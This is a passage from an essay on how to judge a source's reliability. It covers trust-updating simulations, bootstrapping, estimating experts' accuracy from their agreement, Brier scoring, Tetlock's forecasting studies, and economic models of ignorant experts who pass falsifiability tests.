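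The step-by-step method goes wrong because it treats a belief the adviser has just produced as independent of the adviser. The client thinks better of the roof because the adviser praised it, and then counts the adviser's next praise as agreement with his own opinion. Merdes and colleagues explain that after one report, the claim and the source's reliability are no longer independent in the hearer's mind, and that ignoring this makes the final belief depend on the order of the reports. They find the all-at-once method unsatisfactory too. It gives the right probabilities, but only the hearer's initial estimate of reliability affects the final belief in the claim, so in their view the hearer isn't really learning whom to trust. The hearer would also have to remember every report and redo the calculation each time.

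### How well does it work?

Even a flawed method might work well enough in practice. In *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018) used simulations to compare outcome-based and expectation-based updating and to measure the harm from misjudging evidence. As Merdes and colleagues describe the test of Olsson's model, each run involved one claim, true or false, and ten reports on it from the same source. The researchers varied both the source's accuracy and the probability that the claim was true from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, and ran each combination a thousand times. They scored each simulated hearer by the squared difference between its final belief and the truth.

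One hearer used Olsson's equations to revise its trust in the source, starting from an average of two thirds. Another assumed an accuracy of 0.66 and never changed it. A third, ideal hearer knew the source's true accuracy, as someone with a very long record of outcomes would. When the hearers started at 50 per cent on the claim, the one that revised its trust did about as well as the one that kept it fixed. According to von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, it did slightly worse when the source was clearly better than chance. They call the results disastrous for what had seemed the most promising model. Merdes and colleagues later added a step-by-step version of Bovens and Hartmann's model, which scored almost the same as Olsson's.

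Of these hearers, only the ideal one could cope with a source that was usually wrong. Olsson's model can represent such a source, but a hearer who starts out trusting it even mildly will take its first false report as probably true. The next false report then agrees with what the hearer now believes, so trust goes up, just as it would if the reports were consistently true. A hearer who starts with trust of exactly 0.5 does no better, because they learn nothing from any report. No method of estimating reliability can extract the truth from a source that answers at random, since even a hearer who knows that the answers are random can only ignore them.

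The failure with anti-reliable sources may not matter much outside simulations. *How I learned to stop worrying and ignore unwelcome epistemic company* argues that unreliable people are common but uninformative, while reliably wrong people would be informative but are extremely rare. A hearer is much more likely to meet an adviser who is right 55 per cent of the time but sounds like one who is right 90 per cent of the time than to meet one who is reliably wrong. The simulated hearers had no good way to tell the 55 per cent adviser from the 90 per cent one either, unless they already knew something about the claims.

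When the researchers gave the hearers such knowledge, by telling them how often the claim was true across all the runs, the estimates of trust improved. If the claim was nearly always true or nearly always false, Olsson's hearer came close to the source's real accuracy. But its beliefs about the claim improved much less. With a very accurate source and a claim that was nearly always true or nearly always false, it did worse than the hearer with fixed trust, and worse than it had done without the extra knowledge. Merdes and colleagues explain that the hearer relied so heavily on its expectations that it almost ignored the reports. In the rare cases where the claim did not match those expectations, the source was right and the hearer thought it unreliable. Merdes (2018) concludes in *Expectation-Based Bayesian Belief Revision* that the method fails systematically under unfavourable conditions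 but can beat a fixed guess if the hearer's background knowledge is accurate enough.

Fixed trust performs well, which is a real objection to the idea that people need to know how reliable their sources are. Hahn and colleagues explain in their 2024 paper that someone who misjudges the quality of evidence will still reach the truth, given enough of it, as long as the pieces are independent and the person is right about which way each one points. A hearer who assumes 66 per cent accuracy when the real figure is 80 will just take a little longer to reach it. But this requires many independent reports on one question from sources that are better than chance. The client has only one answer about each of a hundred roofs, and whether the adviser is better than chance is part of what he wants to know.

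Expectation-based trust can also polarise groups of people who use it. In the 2024 simulations, groups of 30, 60 or 90 hearers received evidence about one claim, and some could also tell their neighbours what they believed. The researchers called a group polarised if at least one member was more than 99.9 per cent sure of the claim and another was more than 99.9 per cent sure of its denial. Hearers with fixed trust who didn't communicate never polarised. Revising trust by expectation produced polarisation even among hearers who never spoke to one another, and communication made it worse, especially in larger groups. Two people who start with the same trust in a source can come to opposite views of its reliability if they happen to get different evidence first. Von Sydow and colleagues add that hearers who revise their trust this way may take a distrusted source's disagreement as evidence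 for their own side. The result is more worrying than if the researchers had built in some bias, because these hearers had no motive except accuracy.

### Why a source cannot vouch for itself

A client who never learns how the roofs turn out might treat the adviser's own answers as the outcomes. The adviser said that the first roof would last, so the client concludes that it will, and that the adviser was right. Repeating this reasoning for a hundred roofs would give the adviser a perfect record.

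Titelbaum's *Tell Me You Love Me* retells a similar case that the philosopher Jonathan Vogel described in 2000. A driver called Roxanne judges how much petrol she has by reading her fuel gauge. The gauge is reliable, but she has never checked whether it is. One day it reads "full", so she concludes that the tank is full. From the reading and that conclusion, she infers that the gauge was right on this occasion. After doing this for many days, she concludes that the gauge is reliable. Philosophers call this bootstrapping.

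Vogel meant the case as an objection to reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Roxanne's beliefs about the tank come from a reliable gauge, so reliabilism counts them as justified. *The persuasiveness puzzle about bootstrapping* (Melchior, 2020) lists the remaining steps as perception, simple logic and induction from many cases, all of which people use every day. Yet hardly anyone thinks Roxanne has found out whether her gauge works.

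Titelbaum objects to what he calls no-lose investigations, which can support a conclusion but never undermine it. Roxanne knows before she starts that every reading will match her belief about the tank, because she will get that belief from the reading. Her perfect record has a probability of 1 whether the gauge works or the needle is stuck. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, as it was for bad energy, even though a dipstick could easily refute the claim that the tank is full.

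Philosophers disagree about where Roxanne goes wrong. Barnett argues that if a source is in question, it is illegitimate to appeal to it on any matter, not just its own reliability. On this view, Roxanne makes her mistake when she first concludes that the tank is full. *Proper bootstrapping* (2013) replies to another critic, Weisberg, that banning this type of reasoning entirely is unwarranted, and that some fairly modest restrictions will block the objection to reliabilism. Kallestrup (2012), in *Bootstrap and rollback*, examines attempts to accept bootstrapped knowledge and finds them inadequate. These proposals differ about what justification is, but none of them gives Roxanne a reason not to check the gauge against a dipstick.

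The more serious reply is that everyone has to argue like Roxanne at some point. The philosopher William Alston discussed this problem in 1986 as epistemic circularity. An argument is epistemically circular if it concludes that a source of belief is reliable and relies on that source for its premises. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* describes his example of a person who tries to show that the senses are reliable by collecting many beliefs based on perception and counting how many are true. Finding out whether they are true also requires perception. The same difficulty arises for memory and reasoning, so if circularity makes an argument worthless, nobody has good grounds for trusting any of the three.

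Alston concluded that a circular argument can still justify its conclusion. Someone who relies on perception assumes in practice that it is reliable, but on his view doesn't need to justify that assumption first. *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?* argues that accepting this costs more than Alston thought, and *Epistemic Circularity and Transmission Failure* argues that such arguments are not legitimate. Even if Alston is right, a circular argument can't help someone choose between sources. A fortune-teller could confirm a hundred visions by looking into the crystal ball again and report a perfect record. The client also has another way to check the adviser, whereas he can't check all his senses at once without relying on them. He relies on his eyes whichever adviser he hires, so doubting them doesn't favour either one.

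Von Sydow and colleagues raise a related worry that outcome-based updating treats the final observation as certain, when nobody directly observes even a pregnancy, only a belly and later a baby. They ask what justifies complete trust in the outcome, and whether justifying it leads to an endless regress. Their practical answer is that a test of unknown reliability obviously differs from a later result that people can know by ordinary standards.

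As the frost example showed, an outcome doesn't have to be certain to be useful. Suppose the client hires a surveyor who judges 95 per cent of roofs correctly and whose mistakes are unrelated to the adviser's. If the adviser judges 90 per cent correctly, the two will agree on 86 per cent of the roofs (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05). The client can observe the 86 per cent and work back to the adviser's 90 if he knows how accurate the surveyor is and that the surveyor isn't copying the adviser.

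### Can several sources replace outcomes?

When a client doesn't know how accurate either of two experts is, their agreement may be no evidence that they are right. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) shows this with the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A thousand followers add no support to the guru's opinion, even though each is exactly as reliable as the guru.

The proof is short. Write X(H) for "X believes H" and Y(H) for "Y believes H". If a novice, someone who can't judge the matter directly, learns only what X believes, the likelihood ratio is

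P(X(H)|H) / P(X(H)|not-H)

If the novice learns that both believe H, the ratio becomes

[P(X(H)|H) × P(Y(H)|X(H) and H)] / [P(X(H)|not-H) × P(Y(H)|X(H) and not-H)]

A blind follower agrees with X whether or not H is true, so both terms with Y in them equal 1, and the second ratio is the same as the first. Goldman then points out that Y needn't follow X every time for this to happen. If Y adopts 40 per cent of X's opinions, but is just as likely to adopt a false one as a true one, both terms are 0.4 and cancel. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector of X. Y's agreement with X then gives the novice no further reason to believe H.

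If X is right 80 per cent of the time, X's opinion has a likelihood ratio of 4 and raises a novice's confidence in it from 50 per cent to 80. Adding Y, who only repeats X's opinion, leaves it at 80. If Y is also right 80 per cent of the time but makes mistakes independently, their shared opinion has a ratio of 16 and the novice's confidence reaches 94 per cent. Goldman's condition for any gain is that Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong. Y could meet it by doing a separate experiment. Y could also learn from X and still meet it, by examining X's reasons and looking for objections that X had missed. Complete conditional independence, where the truth accounts for all the agreement between them, isn't necessary, but a novice can't assume even partial independence.

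Goldman thinks novices may often have grounds to expect some independence among scientists, who have reason to criticise one another. Those grounds are evidence about how the experts reached their opinions, and they come from outside the opinions themselves. His argument also concerns how much a novice who has some idea of the experts' accuracy should believe a claim. It leaves open whether the novice could learn that accuracy from the experts' agreement.

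Surprisingly, it can. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating the error rates of several observers, such as doctors assessing the same patients, when nobody knows the correct answers. A simple case with three advisers shows why this is possible. Suppose they answer the same long list of yes-or-no questions, each is equally accurate on both kinds, and their mistakes are conditionally independent. Advisers 1 and 2 agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the proportion of questions on which they agree is

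A₁₂ = r₁r₂ + (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)

Let d = 2r − 1 for each adviser, so that d is 0 for an adviser who tosses a coin and 1 for one who is always right. The equation then becomes 2A₁₂ − 1 = d₁d₂, and the other two pairs give d₁d₃ and d₂d₃. Multiplying d₁d₂ by d₁d₃ and dividing by d₂d₃ gives d₁².

Suppose the client finds that advisers 1 and 2 agree on 74 per cent of the questions, 1 and 3 on 66 per cent, and 2 and 3 on 62 per cent. The three products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. For adviser 1, d² is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24, or 0.64, so d is 0.8 and the accuracy is 90 per cent. The same calculation gives 80 per cent for adviser 2 and 70 per cent for adviser 3. The client has learned how accurate all three are without opening any roofs, and the result does not depend on what proportion of roofs he expected to last.

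Two advisers would not have been enough under these assumptions. If they agree on 74 per cent of the questions, their accuracies could be about 90 and 80 per cent, or 100 and about 74 per cent. Dawid and Skene's full method also allows for observers who make one kind of mistake more often than another. It starts with a guess at the true answers, estimates each observer's error rates from that guess, uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats the last two steps until the estimates barely change.

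The method requires the client to assume that the advisers are generally better than chance. Because 0.64 has two square roots, 0.8 and −0.8, accuracies of 10, 20 and 30 per cent would produce exactly the same pattern of agreement as 90, 80 and 70. The assumption is often reasonable, but the agreement can't establish it. The method also fails if too many of the advisers guess at random, since a random guesser agrees with everybody half the time, and that agreement gives no information about anyone else's accuracy.

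Independence is a harder condition to satisfy. Suppose adviser 1 works alone and is right 90 per cent of the time, while adviser 3 copies every answer from adviser 2, who is right only 60 per cent of the time. Adviser 1 agrees with each of the others on 58 per cent of the questions, while advisers 2 and 3 agree on every question. The same calculation puts accuracy at 100 per cent for advisers 2 and 3 and 58 per cent for adviser 1. The client would dismiss the most accurate adviser and rely on the two who share every mistake. Two AI systems that had learned the same errors could mislead the client in the same way.

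With only three advisers, he couldn't detect this from the answers, because there are three rates of agreement and three unknown accuracies. Four advisers form six pairs, so their rates of agreement may be inconsistent with any set of four accuracies, which would suggest that some of them are copying. But some kinds of dependence produce no inconsistency. Suppose four surveyors all learned from a handbook that moss means a roof is about to fail, and this is false. Each looks for moss separately and sometimes misses it or sees it where there is none. Their answers are independent given whether the roof has moss, so the method will estimate quite accurately how good each of them is at finding moss. If the client takes these figures to be their accuracy about whether roofs will last, he can't discover his mistake from the pattern of agreement, even if he adds more surveyors who learned from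 the same handbook. He would have to find out what happened to some of the roofs.

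## How do outcomes make a source usable as a guide?

Predicting whether a roof will leak takes skill, but anyone can see afterwards whether it did. Goldman uses this difference to answer a puzzle that goes back to Plato. In the *Charmides*, Socrates asks how a man can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. If the man knows too little medicine to judge the doctor's answer today, it would seem he can't judge last year's answers either, so a record of them wouldn't help him.

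Goldman replies that novices may be unable to check a claim at one time but easily able to check it at another. His example is the statement that there will be an eclipse of the Sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. Ordinary people in 2000 could only guess whether it was true, but anyone on the street in Santa Fe that day will be able to tell. If someone's claims of this sort keep turning out to be true, novices can infer that this person has some knowledge or method that they lack, even if they don't know what it is and remain novices themselves.

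A repair can also be judged by its outcome. The owner of a broken air conditioner doesn't know what would fix it, but can tell whether it runs after the engineer leaves. Goldman adds that the treated system should recover faster than untreated ones. That condition matters a great deal in medicine, since many patients get better without treatment.

He also points out that many of these questions have far more than two possible answers, which makes lucky guesses unlikely. Suppose a doctor picks the one effective medicine out of a thousand. If an expert would do this half the time and a guesser one time in a thousand, a single success favours expertise by 500 to 1. With yes-or-no questions, an adviser who is right 90 per cent of the time would need eleven right answers in a row to give equally strong evidence that he isn't tossing a coin.

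Novices can then extend their trust beyond the people they have checked. If verified experts train others, the trainees probably have similar knowledge, and novices can also ask verified experts about others in the field. This is one way to support the licence or friend's recommendation that the client in the first section might have relied on. Such support is weaker than a direct check, because a good roofer may be a poor teacher or a lenient examiner, and Goldman accepts that some experts pass on their skill better than others. He also admits that novices only occasionally know the records of the experts in front of them. A juror, for instance, can't leave the court to find out how often each expert witness has been right.

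### Scoring probabilities

Advisers often give probabilities instead of a plain yes or no, so the hearer needs a way to score them. The usual one is the Brier score, which dates from 1950. For N forecasts it is

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

where p is the stated probability of an event and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 1. Suppose a forecaster gives ten events an 80 per cent chance and eight of them happen. Each of the eight adds (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04, and each of the other two adds 0.8², or 0.64. The total is 1.6, so the score is 0.16. Someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25 whatever happens.

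Forecasters do best under this rule by stating what they believe. If a type of event happens with probability q and the forecaster says p, the average score over many such events will be (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p equals q.

The same algebra splits the score into parts. Group the forecasts by the probability stated, and let f be the proportion of events in a group that happened. Let b be the base rate, the proportion of all the events that happened. Then

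Brier score = average of (p − f)² − average of (f − b)² + b(1 − b)

with each group counting in proportion to its size. The first term is the calibration error, which is zero if events happen as often as the forecaster says. The second is the resolution, which measures how well the forecaster separates likely cases from unlikely ones. The last term depends only on the events, so no forecaster can change it.

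Suppose three forecasters cover the same hundred days, forty of which are wet. The second and third split the days into the same two groups of fifty, one with 35 wet days and the other with 5.

| Forecast | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 per cent every day | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 70 per cent for the wetter group, 10 for the drier | 0 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| 90 per cent for the wetter group, 10 for the drier | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

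The first forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but someone who already knows that 40 per cent of days are wet learns nothing from him about tomorrow. The third is overconfident but still scores much better, because his forecasts distinguish one day from another. This makes the ten forecasts at 80 per cent less impressive. They all belong to one group, so their resolution is zero, and someone who knew only that such events happen eight times in ten could have made them. Similarly, an adviser who gives every roof the average chance for the district would help a client who didn't know the average, but couldn't help him choose between two houses.

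### Tetlock's test of political experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock (2017) describes the best-known attempt to keep score in this way in *Expert Political Judgment*, first published in 2005. He followed 284 experts from politics, universities, business and journalism for about twenty years, according to WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*. Jason Collins explains the design in his review of the book, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. Each question had three possible outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75 per cent, between 1.75 and 3.25, or above 3.25. The expert divided ten points among them according to how likely each seemed. Tetlock scored the answers for calibration and discrimination, which is close to resolution in the table.

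*Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) puts the number of predictions at about 28,000. Other accounts give more than 82,000, probably because they count each of the three outcomes separately. On average, the experts were slightly more accurate than someone giving each outcome an equal chance, and slightly less accurate than a simple rule that predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models did better than all of them.

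The experts typically had a doctorate and averaged twelve years' experience, but Collins reports that neither longer experience nor working in their own field made them noticeably more accurate. Their style of thinking did make a difference. Tetlock divided them into "hedgehogs" and "foxes", names he borrowed from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs apply one big idea to everything and often call an outcome certain or impossible. Foxes draw on many sources and often say "however". The foxes had better calibration and discrimination. According to the blog post *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, the best foxes' predictions explained 20 per cent of the variance in outcomes and the worst hedgehogs' less than 7 per cent. Hedgehogs did worse in their own fields than outside them.

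The study supports a narrower claim than that experts are useless, which is how people often cite it. The Berkeley undergraduates who answered as a comparison group did far worse than the experts. According to Collins, the economist Bryan Caplan objected that Tetlock asked hard questions and offered only sensible answers, which helped the random guesser by ruling out absurd forecasts such as growth of a million per cent. Collins accepts this but thinks the simple rule is the fairer comparison, and the experts did badly against that too. He adds that many of the experts probably answered without much thought, since they had nothing at stake, so the results may understate what they could do with more effort.

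The study also shows why somebody has to write forecasts down. After an event happened, many experts remembered giving it a higher probability than they had. When Tetlock confronted them with their failures, they often said that the prediction had nearly come true, but almost none made that excuse for anyone else. Anyone who relied on the experts' own accounts would have overestimated their accuracy.

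### Correcting an overconfident source

A record of outcomes can make a badly calibrated source useful. In the Knowledge at Wharton interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock said that when his experts were 90 per cent sure of something, it happened about 70 per cent of the time. Taken at face value, forecasts like these have a Brier score of 0.25, the same as always saying 50 per cent. But a hearer who knows the record can read "90" as 70, which improves the score to 0.21. This improvement comes entirely from knowing how often the experts had been right.

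The hearer can correct words in the same way. According to a review of *Superforecasting*, a later book that Tetlock co-wrote, about 15 per cent of the events that his experts gave little or no chance did happen, and about 27 per cent of the "sure things" didn't. So "impossible" from these experts meant roughly one chance in seven. Kent wanted analysts to agree on what "probable" meant before using it, but a hearer with a long enough record can work out the meaning afterwards if the source used the word consistently.

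This remedy can only repair calibration. If an adviser's "90 per cent" events happen no more often than his "30 per cent" events, correcting both gives the same number, and the hearer learns only the base rate. A correction based on a whole group may also be wrong for one member, since hedgehogs and foxes differed so much. The correction also has to come from similar questions. Gardner and Tetlock note that weather forecasts lose accuracy after three or four days and beyond a week are about as good as a coin toss. A good record of forecasting tomorrow's weather is therefore no reason to trust the same person's forecast for next month.

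People may not act on a record even when they have one. Gardner and Tetlock retell a story about the economist Kenneth Arrow, who as a young statistician in the Second World War found that the army's month-long weather forecasts were worthless. He warned his superiors, who told him that the commanding general knew this but needed the forecasts "for planning purposes".

### Feedback also trains the source

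Outcomes affect how much a source knows. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career studying errors in intuitive judgement, while Gary Klein had studied how experts such as fire commanders make good decisions quickly. They expected to disagree about when to trust an expert's intuition, but their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, reported that they mostly agreed. They concluded that it depends on how predictable the expert's environment is and whether the expert has had a chance to learn its regularities.

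Maital (2009) lists a predictable environment, or one of "high validity", among the conditions considered necessary for skilled intuition. In such an environment, the signs an expert can see have a stable relation to what happens next. Collins, in *Expertise*, gives chess and poker as examples and contrasts them with the stock market, where the price should already reflect any public sign of future gains. A valid environment can still involve luck, since a good poker player may lose a hand even though good play reliably improves the odds. The expert also needs long practice with quick, clear feedback. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, point out that experience can provide accurate feedback only if the task is predictable.

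Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could detect life-threatening infections before the babies' blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't explain how. Researchers asked them about particular cases and found that they were using a range of signs, some of which had not appeared in the nursing or medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The nurses' reasons would have given others little basis for trusting them, and a reader of the textbooks might have thought some of the signs were mistakes. But the blood tests could show whether a nurse was right, and they came back soon enough for her to learn from them.

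As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt he could predict how well each would do. Results from the officer school indicated that his assessments had almost no value, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate. He called this the illusion of validity. So feedback does not always cure overconfidence, and a listener can't substitute an expert's certainty for a track record.

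Shanteau (1992) argued in *Competence in experts* that researchers disagreed about how good experts are because they had studied different kinds of work. Those who thought poorly of experts had mostly looked at fields concerned with behaviour, such as clinical psychology, while those who thought well of them had looked at more static fields, such as physics. On his account, experts tend to become skilled when they judge things instead of people's behaviour, face similar problems repeatedly and find out how they did. Weather forecasters, bridge players and racetrack bookmakers, who all get frequent results, are well calibrated in their own fields.

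A weather forecaster who gives a chance of rain every day gets 365 outcomes a year, and each is a fair test because the forecast does not affect the weather. A family doctor may see far more patients than that and learn less, because a recovery seldom shows whether the diagnosis was right, as with the passing virus in the first section. Patients who stay ill may go to a different doctor, so the first never hears of the mistake. Feedback also varies within medicine, since the nurses had blood tests to settle the question. A hearer therefore has to ask what feedback a source gets on this kind of question, as well as what the source's profession is.

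*The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment* (1997) reports that weather forecasters' temperature and precipitation forecasts were highly accurate, with much greater differences between the two tasks than between forecasters. Knowing how predictable something is may help a listener more than knowing which forecaster to ask.

Political forecasters get less regular feedback, but organisers can supply some. In 2011 IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence community, launched a tournament in which five teams forecast political and economic events. Gardner and Tetlock write that Tetlock's team planned to measure the thinking styles of 2,400 volunteers, assign them to groups that would encourage different approaches, and combine their forecasts statistically. Other teams planned to use methods such as prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes. The tournament produced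 more than a million forecasts. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that the data suggested people can spot and cultivate forecasting talent in ways earlier work had not discovered. He isn't a neutral judge, because he led one of the teams, but the organisers could compare all the teams on the same events. The average expert in his first study was therefore a poor guide to how well people can forecast when they are trained and their forecasts are measured.

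### Short records, rare events and slow outcomes

A short record proves little. If a source gives ten events an 80 per cent chance each, but such events happen only half the time, there is still about a 5 per cent chance that at least eight will come true. A perfectly calibrated source has a 12 per cent chance of getting six or fewer. Even with a hundred forecasts at 80 per cent, the number that come true will often be several away from eighty by luck alone. The hearer also needs a separate sample for each probability the source uses.

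Rare events make it much harder to judge a source by outcomes. Suppose one adviser puts the yearly chance of a serious flood at 1 per cent and another puts it at 5 per cent. After twenty years without a flood, the record favours the first adviser by only 2.3 to 1, although the second predicts five times the risk. The Brier score helps little. If floods come one year in a hundred, an adviser who always says there is no risk will score 0.01 on average, and one who always gives the correct 1 per cent will score 0.0099. That difference in advice would matter a great deal to a town deciding whether to build a flood wall, but it barely changes the score.

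When outcomes are slow, a client can look at advice from ten years ago, but the adviser may have changed methods since then, and a firm may have changed most of its staff. Sources can also use the delay as an excuse. Some of Tetlock's hedgehogs said he hadn't waited long enough for the trends they had identified to show. Collins points out that the hedgehogs' ideologies differed so much that only a few of them could be right about those trends. The excuse might be correct for one or two of them, but a hearer couldn't tell which.

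### Trusting good records too soon

Track records may mislead people who use them too early, even when everyone has perfect access to them. In *Track Records*, Huang built a computer model in which a community of scientists tries to find out how often a coin lands heads. There are six possible answers, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. In each round, every scientist tosses the coin once and revises their opinion, some more accurately than others. They then blend their revised opinion with the average opinion of the scientists whose predictions have been best so far. The most selective scientists listen only to the top 5 per cent, and the most open-minded listen to the top half. Everyone can see everyone else's record, which Huang measures by subtracting the Brier score from 1, so a higher number is better.

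Huang compared this community with one whose members ranked each other by record but formed their opinions alone. Across 600 runs of 100 tosses, the scientists who listened to the best performers ended up less accurate on average. The scientists whose advice others sought most were also less often the most accurate.

Huang attributes this to early luck. After only a few tosses, some scientists have good records by chance, and others adopt their opinions. Everyone's views then become so similar that their later records hardly differ. If the coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time, a scientist who believes the figure is 72 per cent will predict almost as well as one who believes it is 70. When Huang made the scientists wait until the 51st toss before listening to anyone, their accuracy improved greatly. Having half of them choose at random whom to listen to helped only a little.

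The model leaves out much of real science, and it concerns people who keep changing one another's minds, whereas a client who compares two roofers doesn't alter either roofer's opinions. Huang also discusses a similar model by Bruner and Holman that gave much more optimistic results, partly because its scientists learned slowly whom to consult. But her result weakens Goldman's suggestion that novices can rely on experts to vouch for each other, because experts can see each other's records clearly and still give the most recognition to colleagues who were lucky early on.

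### Can a novice read the record?

Neil Levy makes a more basic objection in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (*Erkenntnis*, 2024). He agrees that a good track record is a sign of a good expert, but argues that in the disputes where novices most need help, they would have to be experts themselves to assess the record.

He starts with a car mechanic. If new brake pads work well, the driver knows that the mechanic can fit brake pads, but not that the old ones needed replacing. The driver could ask how often friends' mechanics advise new pads, but the friends may drive differently or on different roads. A fair comparison would require many drivers assigned to mechanics at random. The driver has a record of the mechanic's claims to be able to do a job, but also needs a record of the mechanic's claims that a job is necessary.

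In public disputes, experts may not agree on what happened. Levy's example is the argument over Covid lockdowns, in which economists accused epidemiologists of ignoring the harm that a slower economy does to health. To settle this, people would need to know how recessions affect deaths, and researchers still disagree about the recession of 2008. By one estimate, it caused at least 10,000 extra suicides in Europe and North America, and by another, more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in the mostly wealthy countries of the OECD. But there is also evidence that total deaths tend to fall in a recession. If specialists can't agree on the outcome, a novice can't use it to decide which of them was right. Sometimes one side also deliberately obscures the record. Levy notes that climate change deniers accuse scientists of manipulating the temperature data, a claim that novices can't easily test.

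Philosophers call it epistemic trespassing when an expert in one field passes judgement on a question in another. Such judgements are usually unreliable. Levy argues that a novice who decides between rival experts in a lasting dispute is doing much the same thing with even less expertise.

Levy's objection has most force where the outcome is in dispute. He concedes that some track records are easy to read, but says that disputes with such records tend not to last, so people have usually applied the test already. The disputes people still have are therefore a poor sample of the questions on which track records help. Hardly anyone argues about when the next eclipse will be, because astronomers' predictions have kept coming true in front of everyone. Levy's argument shows only that track records can't be expected to settle the disputes that remain, not that they rarely help novices.

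The driver in his example could also take the old brake pads to a second garage and ask whether they were worn out, without saying what the first mechanic had said. Levy would reply that the driver is then relying on the second garage. In his view, people use signs such as track records and credentials to extend trust from sources they already trust to new ones, and this works only if the sources they started with were the right ones. Goldman's chain of experts vouching for experts starts from outcomes that anyone can see. Without such an outcome, the chain has to start from someone the hearer already trusts.

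## Can a source that knows nothing pass the checks?

So far, the client has asked the questions and the adviser has answered them. But a source that wants to look informed may be able to choose its own claims with the check in mind. Economists who study the testing of experts have found that such a source can pass many checks that look demanding, including Popper's, without knowing anything about the subject.

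### Naming a colour at random

Olszewski and Sandroni turn Popper's criterion into a contract between a tester, Alice, and a supposed expert, Bob. Someone is about to draw a ball from an urn, and the ball may be any of n colours. Alice doesn't know what the urn holds, but Bob says he does. If he calls every colour possible, no draw can contradict him, so Alice demands a falsifiable claim, one that rules out at least one colour. She pays him u for the claim, but he loses a larger amount, d, if the ball is a colour he ruled out.

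Suppose Bob has never seen inside the urn. If he simply names red, the urn may contain nothing but red balls. But he can pick a colour at random, giving each a probability of 1/n. Whatever colour the ball turns out to be, there is only a 1/n chance that he named it, so his expected payoff is

u − d/n

With ten colours, a reward of 2 and a penalty of 10, his expected profit is 2 − 10/10 = 1. This holds even if an enemy filled the urn, as long as the enemy couldn't know which colour he would name.

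If Alice raised the penalty above 20, an ignorant Bob would refuse the contract. But so would a Bob who had looked and found all ten colours in equal numbers, because he would still have to call one of them impossible, and it would come up a tenth of the time. Olszewski and Sandroni want a contract that an informed expert will accept whatever the urn holds, but any contract of this kind that meets that condition also attracts an ignorant expert. Making Bob rule out more colours doesn't help, because it raises the risk for informed and ignorant experts alike.

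Alice might reasonably drop that condition. With a penalty of 30, Bob will accept only if he knows of a colour that makes up less than one ball in fifteen. Alice loses the experts who know that the colours are evenly mixed, but she also gets rid of the ones who know nothing.

She can even keep some of the experts with evenly mixed urns if they can learn more. Suppose such an expert can, at a cost of 0.5, learn enough about the coming draw to name a colour with only a 2 per cent chance of appearing. With the penalty at 30, he expects to gain 2 − 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.9, while someone who can only guess expects to lose 1. The demand for a falsifiable claim now separates the two because only the expert can reduce his risk.

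### Falsifiable theories that almost never fail

Olszewski and Sandroni prove that if Alice asks only for a falsifiable theory, even unlimited data won't protect her from a guesser. More data should help if she instead makes Bob rule out a colour for each urn. With twenty urns, a guesser would have only a 12 per cent chance of never being proved wrong.

In their general model, Alice sees one new outcome in every period, forever. Before the first outcome, Bob announces a theory that gives the probabilities of the next outcome after every possible history, and he can't revise it later. The theory is falsifiable if, whatever has happened so far, it gives some continuation zero probability. By the theorem, however small the reward and however large the penalty, Bob can randomize his choice of falsifiable theory so that his expected payoff is positive whatever the data turn out to be.

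Most of the assumptions favour Alice. She never stops testing, Bob minds a distant penalty as much as an immediate one, and he can owe any amount. Bob knows nothing about the process and is an extreme pessimist who judges each strategy by the data that would be worst for it. If he accepts the contract, a less pessimistic impostor will too.

Bob can do this with coin tosses, for example. He divides the future into blocks of 21 tosses, then 22, then 23 and so on. For each block he picks one exact sequence of heads and tails at random and declares it impossible. The first block has a 1 in 2²¹ chance of matching his sequence and the second has a 1 in 2²² chance. The chance that any block ever matches is at most 1 in 2²⁰, or less than one in a million. He can therefore accept a penalty of a million for a reward of 1 and still expect a small profit. His theory always rules something out, as Popper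 required, but Alice learns practically nothing about the coin from it.

In the twenty-urn example, Alice decided how much each claim had to rule out. Here she lets Bob decide, and he rules out only things that almost never happen.

### Rewarding success and penalising failure

Olszewski and Sandroni then ask whether some other contract would do better. In their "verification contract", Alice may charge Bob a fee at the start. Once the data come in, any payment goes to Bob, for a theory that fits them. They prove, under some technical conditions, that if informed experts accept such a contract, ignorant ones will too. Bob would also rather stay ignorant than pay even a tiny amount to learn the truth.

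The proof sets up a game between Bob and Nature. However Nature generates the data, the true theory would earn Bob a good expected payoff. A minimax theorem for games in which one side's gain is the other's loss then implies that Bob can do almost as well, whatever the data, by choosing a theory at random from a single fixed probability distribution.

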